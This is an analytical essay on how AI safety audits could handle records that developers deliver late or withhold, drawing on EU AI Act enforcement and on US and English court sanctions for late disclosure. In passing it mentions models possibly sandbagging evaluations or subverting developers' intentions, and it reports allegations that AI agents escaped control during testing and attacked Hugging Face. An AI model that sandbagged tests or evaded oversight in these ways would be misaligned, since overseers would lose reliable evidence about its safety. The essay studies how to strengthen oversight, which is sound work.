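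Under *Article 92* of the EU AI Act, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself if the information provided is insufficient, or to investigate risks that could affect the whole EU. The Commission may appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code. An incomplete answer to a request for records may therefore lead to a more intrusive inspection. *Article 93* also lets the Commission request that a provider restrict a model's sale, withdraw it or recall it.

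The European Commission's *Article 101* allows fines of up to 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It expressly covers ignored requests for documents, incomplete answers and refusal of access for an evaluation. The provider must have acted intentionally or negligently, so the Commission could fine it for careless record-keeping but not for a storage failure despite reasonable care. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must present its preliminary findings and hear the provider. The fine must be proportionate to the nature, gravity and duration of the breach. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase it.

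These powers give little direct help to an auditor hired by a developer. If Anthropic refused to give Accenture a transcript, it would not breach Article 91, because that article covers only requests from the Commission. If the Commission had appointed Accenture to evaluate a model on its behalf, refusing access could lead to a fine. The Commission could also request the transcript itself, but these articles don't give a hired auditor the right to make it do so.

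### The implementing regulation

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted on July 20 and in force from August 10, sets out the detailed procedure and describes access to models more fully than the AI Act does. The Commission can ask for model weights (the parameters learned in training), the infrastructure that hosts the model, and every level of access that the provider's own employees have. The provider must grant access "without undue delay" and within the Commission's time limit, free of technical constraints that would materially impede the evaluation. The Commission can also require the provider to switch off logging that would track the evaluators' work.

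Several of the procedural rules deal with late or defective information:

- **Extensions.** The provider must ask before the deadline expires and give reasons. The Commission considers how well the provider has substantiated them and whether more time would harm the investigation.
- **Unusable files.** A digital file that the Commission cannot use counts as not received, but the Commission must tell the sender and allow a reasonable time to fix it.
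- **Late evidence in defence.** The provider has at least 21 days to respond to preliminary findings. The Commission need not consider information that arrives after its deadline.
- **Late claims of confidentiality.** If a company does not identify and justify its business secrets in time, the Commission may treat the information as non-confidential.
- **Incomplete information.** The Commission can reopen a case that it closed on the basis of incomplete, incorrect or misleading information.

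The rule on late evidence in defence lets the Commission ignore evidence that a provider failed to produce in time. It is milder than a strict exclusion rule because the Commission may still choose to consider the material. The Commission can ignore a late test run that would help the provider, but the rule does not stop it from using one that shows a danger. The rule applies only when the Commission is considering a fine, and does not govern a provider's answer to an earlier request for records.

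The Commission can also order interim measures before it opens proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. It needs prima facie evidence of an infringement and an urgent reason, such as a risk of serious damage to health. Withholding records might count as the infringement, but the Commission would still have to show urgency, which could be difficult without the missing safety records.

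One weakness of the regulation is how it deals with delay. *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026), written for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, points out that the AI Act and an earlier draft of the regulation both mention periodic penalty payments, which accumulate for as long as a company fails to comply, but set no grounds, procedure or maximum for them. The final regulation does not add these. A one-off fine gives a company less reason to hurry once it has missed the deadline than periodic payments would, although the Commission has to take the length of the breach into account.

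A provider cannot easily avoid a fine by waiting. The Commission has five years to impose one, and if the conduct is ongoing, that period starts when the conduct ends. Each request for information restarts the period, up to a general limit of ten years.

### The first information requests

The Commission used its new powers within a month of gaining them. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to August 24, 2026, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives August 29. The earlier date seems more likely, since August 29 was a Saturday.

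Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One concerned safety, security, monitoring after release, and independent external evaluations. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, confirmed to Euractiv that the Commission was demanding information from leading developers, but she did not name them (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). Answers about external evaluations could give the Commission information on audit arrangements that are mostly private.

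It is less clear whether a developer could safely ignore one of these requests. Mätzler reports that they were titled "Simple request for information". Mondaq explains that, for certain AI systems the AI Office supervises, a company does not have to answer a "simple" request but can be fined if it answers and misleads the office. These requests, however, went to providers of general-purpose models under Article 91, which does not distinguish between simple and formal requests. Article 91 requires the provider to supply the information, and Article 101 allows a fine for failing to comply. The requests were therefore probably binding despite their title. A provider that ignored one might still object that Article 91 requires a warning only about fines for bad answers, not for giving no answer.

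How often the Commission will impose fines is uncertain. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that a Commission official promised "constructive dialogue" with providers. Researchers and civil-society groups urged the Commission to use its new tools early, and one of them predicted that the first three to six months would set the tone for years. Fines can also draw political criticism. When the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies.

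### The Digital Services Act

EU law on online platforms offers a closer model for audits by private firms. Under Article 37 of the Digital Services Act, very large platforms and search engines must pay for an independent audit every year. They must give the auditor access to all relevant data and premises, answer its questions and help it carry out the audit in a timely manner, and they must not obstruct it. If the auditor cannot examine something or reach an opinion, its report must explain why.

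The Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaching these duties. The act also has express rules on periodic penalty payments, which Uuk points out the AI Act lacks. A platform that stalls its auditor therefore risks both a fine and penalty payments that add up as the delay continues.

Audits under Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act are only an analogy for AI audits. They check whether a platform meets its duties under that act, on matters such as illegal content and advertising, and cover an AI company only if it runs a service that the European Commission has designated. But the act shows that a legislature can pair an auditor's right to data with a fine for obstruction, which the Illinois act does not clearly do.

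### Voluntary agreements

Until the Illinois audits begin, outside auditors in the United States will depend mostly on agreements with developers. The voluntary White House pledge gives auditors no legal right to records. Accenture would be pressing its own client if it pushed Anthropic hard for missing files. OpenAI could decline a request from Transluce for extra material without breaching their agreement.

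If a contract does promise a record, the auditor could sue for it, but in practice this is a weak remedy. Contract damages usually compensate for financial loss, and an auditor that receives its full fee loses little money when a record is missing. A court might order the developer to hand over the record, but probably not before a model release that is days away. The public are most likely to suffer from a bad audit, but they are not parties to the contract.

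The main sanction is currently embarrassment, when an evaluator reports publicly that the developer refused to provide data. Some evaluators, such as SecureBio, need the developer's approval to publish, so the developer can block even that.

But voluntary promises can gain legal force. Once Illinois's framework duty begins in 2028, a large developer can be fined for breaking a promise of auditor access that it wrote into its framework. If a provider offers commitments, the European Commission can make them binding. It must also take into account commitments under the EU's voluntary code of practice when it sets a fine. Soares reports that the code's signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, but not Meta.

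### The size of the fines

A developer with revenue of $40 billion a year would take in $1 million, Illinois's maximum penalty for a first violation, in about 13 minutes.

| Instrument | Maximum fine | Time to earn it at $40 billion a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Illinois, first violation | $1 million | 13 minutes |
| Illinois, each later violation | $3 million | 39 minutes |
| FRONTIER Act bill, one violation lasting 14 days | $14 million | 3 hours |
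| EU AI Act, 3% of turnover | $1.2 billion | 11 days |

The comparison shows the size of a fine relative to a developer's revenue, which doesn't indicate how easily the developer could pay it. A developer with $40 billion in sales may still be losing money. The 3% figure is also a maximum. EU fines must be proportionate, so the Commission would be unlikely to fine a company $1.2 billion because one transcript arrived two weeks late.

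Whether a fine deters a developer depends on how the expected fine compares with what the developer gains by withholding the record. Suppose that a bad test result would delay a launch by a week and cost the developer $5 million in profit, and that a developer who withholds the result has a one-in-four chance of being caught and fined. A developer that cared only about money would withhold the result unless the fine was more than $20 million. The Illinois maximum is far below that, and the $14 million available under the federal bill is also too low. The EU maximum is more than high enough, but only if the Commission requested the missing record.

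The Illinois cap matters more to smaller companies. A developer just above the act's $500 million revenue threshold would take about 17 hours to earn $1 million. Because the cap does not rise with revenue, it least affects the largest developers, which can best afford the computing power for the most capable models.

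## How courts sanction late disclosure

The fines in these laws punish a developer but do not determine what happens to a record that arrives late. In lawsuits, federal courts in the United States by default bar a party from using evidence it failed to disclose in time. A judge can soften this sanction, replace it with another or, in serious cases, end the lawsuit. These rules bind only the parties to a lawsuit, so they can guide AI audits only by analogy.

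### The duty to disclose

Before a federal trial, the two sides exchange evidence in a stage called discovery. Under Rule 26(a) of the *Federal Rules of Civil Procedure*, each party must hand over some information without waiting for a request, including the names of people likely to have relevant information and the documents it "may use to support its claims or defenses". This information is usually due within 14 days after the parties meet to plan discovery, according to Florida Justice's *Fed. R. Civ. P. 26*. Each party must also name the expert witnesses it may call. An expert hired for the case must normally write a report giving their opinions and the data they considered.

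The automatic duty to hand over documents covers only those that a party may want to use itself. A manufacturer doesn't have to volunteer a test that makes its product look dangerous, so the other side has to ask for it. The official text published by GovInfo (2016) includes several rules that make it harder to hide a refusal:

- A party that objects to a request for documents must state whether it is withholding anything because of the objection, though it need not list every document.
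- A party that claims legal privilege must describe what it is holding back in enough detail for others to assess the claim.
- A party worried about trade secrets can ask the judge to limit how it reveals them.

Rule 26(e) also requires a party that learns that its disclosure or answer is materially incomplete or incorrect to correct it "in a timely manner", unless the other side already has the information. If an expert wrote a report, this duty also covers the expert's deposition testimony. Rule 26(g) requires a lawyer to sign the initial and final pretrial disclosures, certifying that they are complete and correct to the best of the lawyer's knowledge after a reasonable inquiry. If the certification is improper and the signer has no substantial justification, the judge must impose a sanction.

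### Exclusion and the alternatives

Rule 37(c)(1) of the *Federal Rules of Civil Procedure* contains the sanction for breaching Rule 26(a) or (e). A judge applies it in steps:

1. Did the party fail to provide information, or to identify a witness, as Rule 26(a) or (e) required?
2. If so, was the failure substantially justified?
3. If it was not justified, was it at least harmless?
4. If it was neither, the party may not use the information or the witness on a motion, at a hearing or at trial.
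5. The judge may also add another sanction, or impose one instead of exclusion.

The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of West Virginia (2016) called the exclusion "self-executing", meaning it applies unless the party that failed to disclose establishes one of the two exceptions. The court quoted the rule's 1993 drafting committee, which wanted "a strong inducement" for parties to disclose material they expect to use as evidence.

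Exclusion gives a party no reason to disclose evidence that would hurt it. A manufacturer that hides a bad test result loses nothing when a judge forbids it to use that result. For such cases the judge needs the other sanctions, which range from mild to fatal:

- ordering the party to pay the expenses, including lawyers' fees, that its failure caused;
- telling the jury about the failure;
- treating a disputed fact as proved;
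- barring the party from supporting or opposing particular claims, or from introducing particular evidence;
- striking out all or part of its pleadings, the documents that set out its side of the case;
- pausing the case until the party complies;
- dismissing a claimant's case, or entering a default judgment against a defendant.

Florida Justice's *Fed. R. Civ. P. 37* lists several of the heavier sanctions under the part of the rule on parties that disobey a court order, but Rule 37(c)(1) also allows them for a failure to disclose. The other side can ask for any of these sanctions, and the judge must give the party at fault an opportunity to be heard before imposing them.

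When a party hides a bad test result, the most fitting sanction is often to treat the disputed fact as proved. If a tyre maker conceals a test of whether its tyre overheats, the judge can order the jury to accept that it does. This gives the opponent roughly what the missing test might have given it, without ending the case.

### The Southern States factors

The best-known test for whether a failure to disclose was justified or harmless comes from *Southern States Rack & Fixture v. Sherwin-Williams*, which the federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit decided in 2003. An expert for Southern States formed a new opinion during the trial, according to CaseMine's *Exclusion of Expert Testimony Under Rule 37(c)(1)*. The trial judge excluded that opinion, Southern States lost, and the appeals court affirmed.

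The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Virginia lists the five factors:

1. how much the evidence surprises the opposing party;
2. whether that party can still cure the surprise;
3. how far the testimony would disrupt the trial;
4. what explanation the late party gives;
5. how important the testimony is.

Judges use the explanation mainly to decide whether the failure was justified, and the other four factors mainly to decide whether it was harmless. Bad faith is not one of the factors, so a judge can exclude evidence that a party disclosed late through carelessness alone. Other courts use slightly different lists. The U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho considers bad faith or wilfulness, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas considers whether postponing the trial would cure the harm.

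Two cases show how much depends on the time left. In *Gilley v. C.H. Robinson*, the judge assumed that a late expert report contained a new opinion but found the lateness harmless, because enough time remained before trial and the judge had reopened discovery so that the other side could respond (Justia). In another case, a company called Deque first supplied a calculation of the damages it was claiming three days before discovery closed, in an expert's rebuttal report. It had left the calculation out of its initial disclosures, its expert disclosures and its answers to written questions. The Fourth Circuit upheld the exclusion of the damages evidence and found that all five factors supported it (National Law Review).

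### One item or the whole testimony

A judge decides how much evidence to exclude by applying the five factors to each part of it, since none of them directly addresses the amount. The part that surprised the opponent may be one test, one opinion or all of the expert's evidence.

In *In re Camp Lejeune Water Litigation*, a case about contaminated water at a US military base, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of North Carolina struck out an expert's late supplemental reports. The claimants had asked for that, not for the expert's removal. In *Vanderberg v. Petco*, an order that excluded only the undisclosed opinions decided the whole case. A man who blamed his injuries on a fall in a pet shop relied on the opinions of two doctors who had treated him, but he had not disclosed either as an expert on time and never supplied a summary of their expected testimony. The U.S. Court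 of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit recounts that the trial judge excluded both doctors' opinions. Because the man needed an expert to prove the cause of his injuries, the judge then ruled for Petco without a trial.

A party may also ask a judge to reject an expert because some of the underlying material is missing. In the Texas case, a company called Nasco sought to exclude an expert's opinions, partly by arguing that he had not produced everything he considered in forming them, but the judge refused. A federal court in Michigan noted, in a redistricting ruling posted by the American Redistricting Project (2023), that Rule 37(c)(1) does not require judges to exclude evidence entirely.

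Suppose, for illustration, that a tyre maker's engineer bases a report on five tests, and that the data from the fifth test arrive two weeks late. The same factors could support a narrow order or a broad one, depending on the facts:

| Factor | Facts that favour excluding only the fifth test | Facts that favour excluding all the engineer's testimony |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Surprise | The opponent already had the other four tests and knew the engineer's conclusion | The late data reveal that the engineer used an undisclosed method in all five tests |
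| Ability to cure | The opponent can challenge the other four tests without the fifth | The opponent would have to repeat all five tests and has no time |
| Disruption | Dropping one test leaves the trial date unchanged | Separating the sound results from the doubtful ones would need new reports from both sides |
| Importance | The other four tests support the conclusion by themselves | The conclusion depends on the fifth test |
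| Explanation | A storage system failed | The engineer held the data back until the opponent's expert had finished |

If the opponent still has time to study the fifth test properly, the judge may decide not to exclude anything. Importance is the hardest of the five factors to apply. Excluding an important test could lead to a wrong verdict, but the opponent also most needs to examine such a test in advance.

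Exclusion applies only to the party that failed to disclose the evidence on time. If a tyre maker is late to disclose a test that went badly, its opponent can still put the result before the jury. Otherwise a party could improve its case by disclosing its worst result late and having the judge exclude it.

The factors leave judges a lot of freedom. The Virginia court noted that trial judges have "particularly wide latitude" to exclude experts who break the disclosure rules, and an appeals court normally overturns such a decision only if the judge abused that discretion. Upholding an exclusion therefore means only that the sanction was permissible, and the appeals court might also have upheld a decision to allow the same evidence.

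### Lost electronic records

Rule 37(e), whose current version took effect on December 1, 2015, covers electronic records that a party should have kept but lost. Before imposing sanctions, a judge must find that the party had a duty to preserve the information because of actual or expected litigation, as the Federal Judicial Center's *Fed. R. Civil P. 37* explains. The judge must also find that the party lost the information by failing to take reasonable steps to preserve it, and that it can't be restored or replaced.

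If the loss harmed the other side, the judge may order measures no greater than necessary to cure the harm, such as letting both sides present evidence about the loss. The judge may impose the most severe measures only after a finding that the party intended to deprive its opponent of the information. These measures are presuming that the lost record was unfavourable, telling the jury that it may or must presume so, dismissing the case, or entering a default judgment.

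Intent matters more when a record is lost than when it is late. A company that carelessly misses the deadline for disclosing a test can lose the right to use that test, but courts do not presume that test logs were damaging when a company carelessly lets its system delete them. One reason is that a judge can exclude a late test without guessing what it contains.

### Goodyear v. Haeger

In 2017 the US Supreme Court considered how much a company should pay for hiding test results. The case, *Goodyear v. Haeger*, began after a Goodyear G159 tyre failed and the Haeger family's motorhome swerved off the road and flipped over. The family blamed heat that the tyre generated at highway speeds, according to Willamette Law Online's *Goodyear Tire & Rubber Co. v. Haegar* (2017).

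The Haegers' lawyers repeatedly asked for Goodyear's internal tests of the tyre, and Goodyear responded slowly. After several years of disputes, the family settled on April 14, 2010, the first day of the trial (Ballotpedia, *Goodyear Tire and Rubber Co. v. Haeger*). Months later their lawyer saw an article about a different lawsuit over the G159, in which Goodyear had produced the results of internal heat and speed tests. Those results indicated that the tyre got unusually hot at highway speeds (Day on Torts, *Amount of Attorneys’ Fees Awarded as Sanction Must be Causally Related*), which was direct evidence for the family's theory of the accident. Goodyear conceded that it had withheld the information (Faegre Drinker, *Supreme Court Decides Goodyear Tire & Rubber Co. v. Haeger*, 2017).

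By then the case had settled, so the judge could not enter a default judgment, according to ABA Journal's *Supreme Court overturns $2.7M sanction for discovery misconduct*. Excluding the tests would have been useless even before the settlement, because Goodyear did not want to use them. The judge instead used the court's inherent authority, a general power to discipline litigants that does not come from any particular rule, to impose a $2.7 million sanction on Goodyear and two of its lawyers. The sum covered the family's legal fees from Goodyear's first misrepresentation to the end of the case.

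The judge acknowledged that the misconduct had not caused all those fees but considered it serious enough to justify the full amount. In case a higher court disagreed, the judge also set a fallback award of $2 million, which left out about $700,000 in fees. The appeals court upheld the larger award over one judge's dissent.

On April 18, 2017, the Supreme Court reversed that decision 8–0 in an opinion by Justice Elena Kagan. According to SCOTUSblog's *Goodyear Tire & Rubber Co. v. Haeger*, the Court held that an award of this kind can cover only the fees that the innocent party incurred because of the misconduct. This is usually called a "but-for" test because the award is limited to costs the party would have avoided but for the bad faith. If a claimant spends $100,000 trying to get hidden test results and $50,000 on medical experts it would have needed anyway, the judge can award only the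 $100,000.

The Court based its ruling on the difference between compensation and punishment, which NCBarBlog's *The U.S. Supreme Court Limits Discovery Sanctions to Compensation, Not Punishment* treats as the main point. Under ordinary civil procedure, a judge can order a party to compensate the other side for the cost of its misconduct. Anything above that cost is punishment, which requires the protections of a criminal case, such as proof beyond a reasonable doubt.

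The Haegers argued that Goodyear would have settled at once if it had disclosed the tests on time, so its misconduct had caused all the later fees. The Court accepted that such a link could justify a full award but found that the record did not establish the link. Even after disclosing the tests, Goodyear could still have argued that the tyre, after more than 40,000 miles of wear, failed because it hit debris on the road. In *Schalmo v. Goodyear*, a Florida case about another motorhome accident, Goodyear had produced the same test results and still chosen to go to trial.

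Litigation and Trial (2017), a legal blog, accused the Court of nit-picking. The complaint reflects a real difficulty, since a victim of withholding must prove what would have happened if the other side had been honest, and the withholding itself often makes that impossible. The Court had unusually good evidence on this question from *Schalmo*, a parallel case, but most litigants have no such case to compare.

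Compensation also deters less than it may appear to. If hiding the tests let Goodyear settle for less, it would keep that saving even after repaying legal fees.

The ruling did not end the dispute over the amount. Goodyear had argued for the $700,000 reduction, which suggested that it accepted the remaining $2 million. According to Wasserman's *Opinion analysis* (2017), the Supreme Court told the appeals court to decide first whether Goodyear had given up its right to challenge that sum. If it had, the $2 million award would stand; otherwise, the trial judge would have to recalculate the fees under the but-for test.

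The decision concerned fee awards under a court's inherent authority, so it does not limit fines that a legislature sets. Rule 37(c)(1) similarly allows a judge to award only the expenses that a failure to disclose caused.

### The Denton test

English courts ask similar questions in a different order. When a party misses a deadline and a sanction follows, it can apply for relief under Rule 3.9 of the Civil Procedure Rules. In November 2013, in *Mitchell v News Group Newspapers*, the Court of Appeal gave strict guidance on when judges should grant relief. A flood of contested applications followed, and some judges refused relief in ways that the court later called "manifestly unjust and disproportionate", according to CMS. In July 2014 the Court of Appeal's *Denton and Others v Th White Ltd and Another* (2014) restated the test in three stages:

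1. Was the breach serious or significant?
2. Why did it happen, and was there a good reason?
3. What would be just in all the circumstances of the case?

At the third stage, judges must give particular weight to efficient litigation at proportionate cost and to compliance with rules and orders. Mondaq's *Denton & Ors v White & Ors* explains that even a serious breach without a good reason does not automatically lead to refusal of relief. A minor breach may also be excused without a good reason. *The Denton Resource 2023* (White and Segal, 2023) describes a 2015 case in which a claimant had failed to notify the defendant of a conditional fee agreement and an insurance policy for legal costs. The court found the breach neither serious nor significant, and held that the lack of a good reason need not weigh heavily against the claimant.

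The Court of Appeal heard three cases together in *Denton*. In the case that gave the test its name, the trial judge had let the claimants serve additional witness statements late, as Fenwick Elliott's *Denton and others v TH White Ltd and another* describes. The Court of Appeal reversed that decision because the late statements had forced the judge to postpone the trial. In another of the three, a party filed a costs budget 45 minutes late, and the court granted relief.

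If a missed deadline can decide a case, the opposing party has a reason to exploit every small breach. The *Denton* judgment, quoted in *Denton and Others v TH White Ltd and Others*, warns that parties who "opportunistically and unreasonably" oppose relief from sanctions waste court time and breach their own duty to help the court.

### What courts are trying to achieve

These sanctions most immediately aim to be fair to the opponent. *Dero Roofing, LLC v. Triton, Inc* (2023), from the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida, describes the purpose of expert disclosure as preventing "litigation by surprise" and ensuring that each side can prepare. The choice of sanction therefore depends largely on whether the opponent can still study the late evidence. If it can, a judge may be able to restore fairness with extra time and an award of costs.

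A party that could always disclose late and pay only for the delay would have little reason to be punctual, so deterrence requires a stronger sanction. IP Update, reporting on the *Deque* case, quotes the Fourth Circuit's remark that Rule 37(c)(1) "gives teeth" to the disclosure duties. The automatic sanction also affects parties in other lawsuits, who can see in advance what may happen if they miss a deadline.

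Courts also have to keep cases moving. A postponed trial delays other litigants waiting for the same judge, even if it harms nobody in the case itself. Rule 3.9 reflects this need by referring to efficient litigation, as does Rule 1 of the American rules with its aim of a "just, speedy, and inexpensive" outcome (reproduced by Lewis & Clark Law School, 2024).

Accuracy often conflicts with the other aims. If a late test is genuine and would settle the main question in the case, excluding it makes a wrong verdict more likely. The exception for harmless failures and the option of a milder sanction reduce this risk but do not remove it. Courts accept the remaining risk partly because, in an ordinary lawsuit, the party hurt by the exclusion is usually the one that disclosed the evidence late.

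## How an audit differs from a lawsuit

Excluding late evidence deters late disclosure in lawsuits because litigants want the judge or jury to consider their evidence. An AI developer with a bad test result usually wants it left out of the audit, so a rule that excludes late results can help the developer. In a lawsuit, an opponent would demand the bad result and use it, but an audit has no opponent.

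| | Lawsuit | Third-party AI audit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Source of access | Court rules and orders, with sanctions for disobedience | A contract with the developer or, from 2028 in Illinois, a statute |
| Opposing party | An opponent that gains from finding hidden evidence | None; the auditor should be neutral |
| Decision-maker | A judge or jury | The auditor for its own opinion; the developer, and occasionally a regulator, for the release |
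| Who pays | In the United States, usually each side pays its own lawyers and experts | Usually the developer, though some evaluators take no payment |
| Burden of proof | Usually on the claimant | In principle on the developer, which has to support its safety claim |
| Question to decide | Whether someone broke a legal duty, and what they owe | Whether the evidence supports a claim about a model, or whether the developer followed its own rules |
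| Finality | Final after any appeals; courts seldom reopen a case | Provisional; new evidence or a new model version can undermine the opinion |
| Publication | Judgments and most hearings are public; much of the exchanged evidence is not | Often a summary or redacted report, on terms the developer helped to set |
| Appeal | The losing party can go to a higher court | Usually none; the developer may dispute a draft, but the public cannot |

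### Access, burden of proof and finality

State lawyers can demand evidence before they sue. On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, alleging that it had "misled and endangered the public" by testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). His office had served the company with an investigative subpoena, a binding demand for information, in October (IBTimes UK, *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*). California alleges that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly reported only 27 incidents (IBTimes UK, *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*).

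No court has tested these allegations, and the figure of 80 counts losses of control, not successful attacks. OpenAI told reporters that it had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to address the problem (Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026)). The difference also does not show that OpenAI broke a duty to report. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, covers only narrowly defined "critical safety incidents", and even the Hugging Face attack did not qualify, as Goyal, Cen and Ho point out in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026). But if the figures are right, the state's lawyers learned of more than 50 incidents that OpenAI had not made public, whereas the three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack by agreement had seven questions about that one incident.

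The burden of proof favours the auditor. California has to prove its case, and Bonta complains that the true extent of the violations is unknown because OpenAI has not been transparent. In an audit, a developer that presents a safety case has to support its own claim. A missing record therefore weakens the safety case even if nobody imposes a penalty, and the auditor can decline to endorse the claim.

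An auditor can lose its advantage over a party to a lawsuit if its contract makes it justify each request. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) describes a "Catch-22" in lawsuits over AI, where a party has to show why it needs the evidence but often cannot do so without seeing it. Embedded evaluators face a similar problem when the developer decides whether to grant their extra requests, and they have no judge to overrule a refusal.

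An auditor also has less need than a court for a strict cut-off. Brundage and colleagues propose that audit conclusions should remain valid only while their assumptions hold, and that a material change should automatically downgrade them. Under those terms, an auditor can consider a record whenever it arrives. In the invented example, though, the developer plans to release the model on day 28, and a correction after that date may come too late for people the model has already harmed.

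The main reason to be wary of excluding reliable evidence from an audit is the risk to the public, who often cannot read the full report. If an auditor ignores a sound test that shows a danger, the public bears the loss, whereas the loss from excluding a sound test in a lawsuit usually falls on the party that disclosed it late.

Who pays also affects the search for evidence. California Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan has pointed out that evaluators sign contracts with the companies they assess, which can create a conflict of interest (Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026)). Clients pay litigators too, but those clients want them to find what the other side is hiding, whereas an auditor's client is usually the company that holds the records.

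### Excluding the fifth run

In the invented example, ground A is the claim that the model lacks a dangerous capability. The auditor has four clean runs for it, and the record of the fifth run arrives two weeks late. An auditor who disregards every late record would judge ground A without the fifth run.

If the fifth run was clean, excluding it for lateness means the developer gets credit for four clean runs instead of five. The auditor's view of the model is then slightly too pessimistic, but the developer has a reason to send its files on time in future. Exclusion works in roughly the same way in court.

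If the model displayed the dangerous capability in the fifth run, ground A is false, no matter how many clean runs the developer can produce. The safety case also describes its own evidence incorrectly, and the auditor can learn this only from the missing record. Excluding that record would leave only the four clean runs as evidence.

| Result of the fifth run | Auditor uses the late record | Auditor excludes the late record |
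| --- | --- | --- |
| Favourable | Five clean runs support ground A | Four clean runs support ground A |
| Unfavourable | One dangerous run refutes ground A | Four clean runs support ground A |

If the auditor excludes a late fifth run, its opinion will be the same whether the model passed or failed that run. Exclusion is meant to discourage delay, but the developer knows the result first, so it could send a clean run on time and get a dangerous one excluded by sending it a day late.

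Courts avoid part of this problem because exclusion under Rule 37 binds only the party that was late. An auditor could do the same by refusing to count a late run in the developer's favour while still counting it against the developer. A developer would then gain nothing from sending a bad run late instead of on time. It could still gain by never sending the run, since a ban on relying on a bad run would not hurt it. If a litigant withheld a damaging record, its opponent could ask the judge to order the litigant to produce it.

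### What courts do about hidden evidence

Courts that exclude late evidence also have powers to deal with a party that hides unfavourable evidence. A judge can compel the party to produce a record and, if it refuses, treat the disputed fact as proved or allow an adverse inference. Audit rules that borrow exclusion without these powers make a mistake, because excluding unfavourable data can then benefit the company that withheld it.

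Court-ordered disclosure has exposed flaws that outsiders could not have found in a product's documentation. Cen and colleagues give the example of FST, a program that analyses DNA evidence. After a federal court ordered disclosure of its source code, an audit found that the program left out some weakly informative data, which could overstate the likelihood of guilt. In *State v. Pickett*, a defendant's lawyers used this finding to argue for access to the code of TrueAllele, a program based on the same method, and a New Jersey court granted it.

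Such orders are not easy to get. Cen and colleagues examined 24 disputes over access to TrueAllele's source code and found that courts declined to compel disclosure in 21 of them. In one, a California court reasoned that published descriptions and validation studies were enough to assess the program. The *Pickett* court found such studies less persuasive, noting that TrueAllele's developer had written six of the seven himself. These cases concerned source code, often belonging to a company that was not a party, so they are weak evidence of how often judges would compel a company to produce its own test results. But they show that a court's power to compel evidence helps a party only if it can persuade the judge to use that power.

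An auditor can draw an adverse inference without a court, because it controls its own opinion, but it is harder for an auditor to compel a developer to hand over records. A statute can give a regulator that power, while an auditor that works by contract has only the developer's promises. OpenAI has promised Apollo Research not to conceal data merely because they could be unfavourable (UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*). This promise is useful because it would cover a bad fifth run, but Apollo would have trouble checking whether OpenAI had kept it. Apollo may also be unable to tell a genuine trade secret from a bad result that OpenAI labels as one.

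### Substitutes for an opposing party

Even with those powers, someone has to suspect that a record exists. An opponent in a lawsuit has a strong motive to look for it, while an auditor may gain little from finding it and could lose a client. A challenger within the audit, a second auditor, a whistleblower or a regulator could each do part of the opponent's job.

The simplest option is to assign part of the audit team to argue that the system is unsafe. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) similarly has evaluators try to verify or falsify the developer's safety claims. According to thezvi, Apollo is assessing four such claims at OpenAI, including that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' intentions and that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. But Apollo has to be open to either answer, while an assigned challenger would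 argue only one side, as a lawyer does.

A challenger would mainly catch weak reasoning. In the invented example, it would ask whether five runs are enough, whether the model was sandbagging, and whether the safeguards in ground B would be adequate if ground A were false. It would also press for the fifth run as soon as the deadline passed. But it would work from the same files as the rest of the team, so it could not find a run that left no trace in them.

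Using a challenger mainly takes staff time. Someone also has to sort the good objections from the bad, because people assigned to criticise a safety case will find fault even with a good one. The developer must not control who serves as the challenger, just as no court would let a litigant choose the opposing lawyers. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI in many cases approves each member of the outside research teams.

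A second auditor could catch the first auditor's mistakes or show that the first was too lenient. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a separate auditor with equivalent access could repeat an audit to check its quality. In the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), more than 100 signatories ask developers to embed several evaluation organisations and let them explain where their conclusions differ. Two auditors that receive the same selected files will overlook the same missing run. The second auditor is more useful if it repeats the test, because if the dangerous behaviour appears again, the developer has gained little by hiding the missing run.

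Goyal and colleagues tested how well auditors can make up for limited access with more queries and computing power. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors, varying the networks' size, the number of queries they could make, and how much of a model's internals they could see. In one task, the networks estimated whether a classifier, a model that sorts cases into categories, treated two groups differently. More queries and larger auditing networks helped more than deeper access. In another task, the networks had to detect whether a developer had substituted the model's response to a different input, and access to the internals was decisive. Both tasks used small classifiers trained for the experiment, so the results may not apply to frontier models. But they suggest that repeating a test works better when a result is missing than when it has been falsified.

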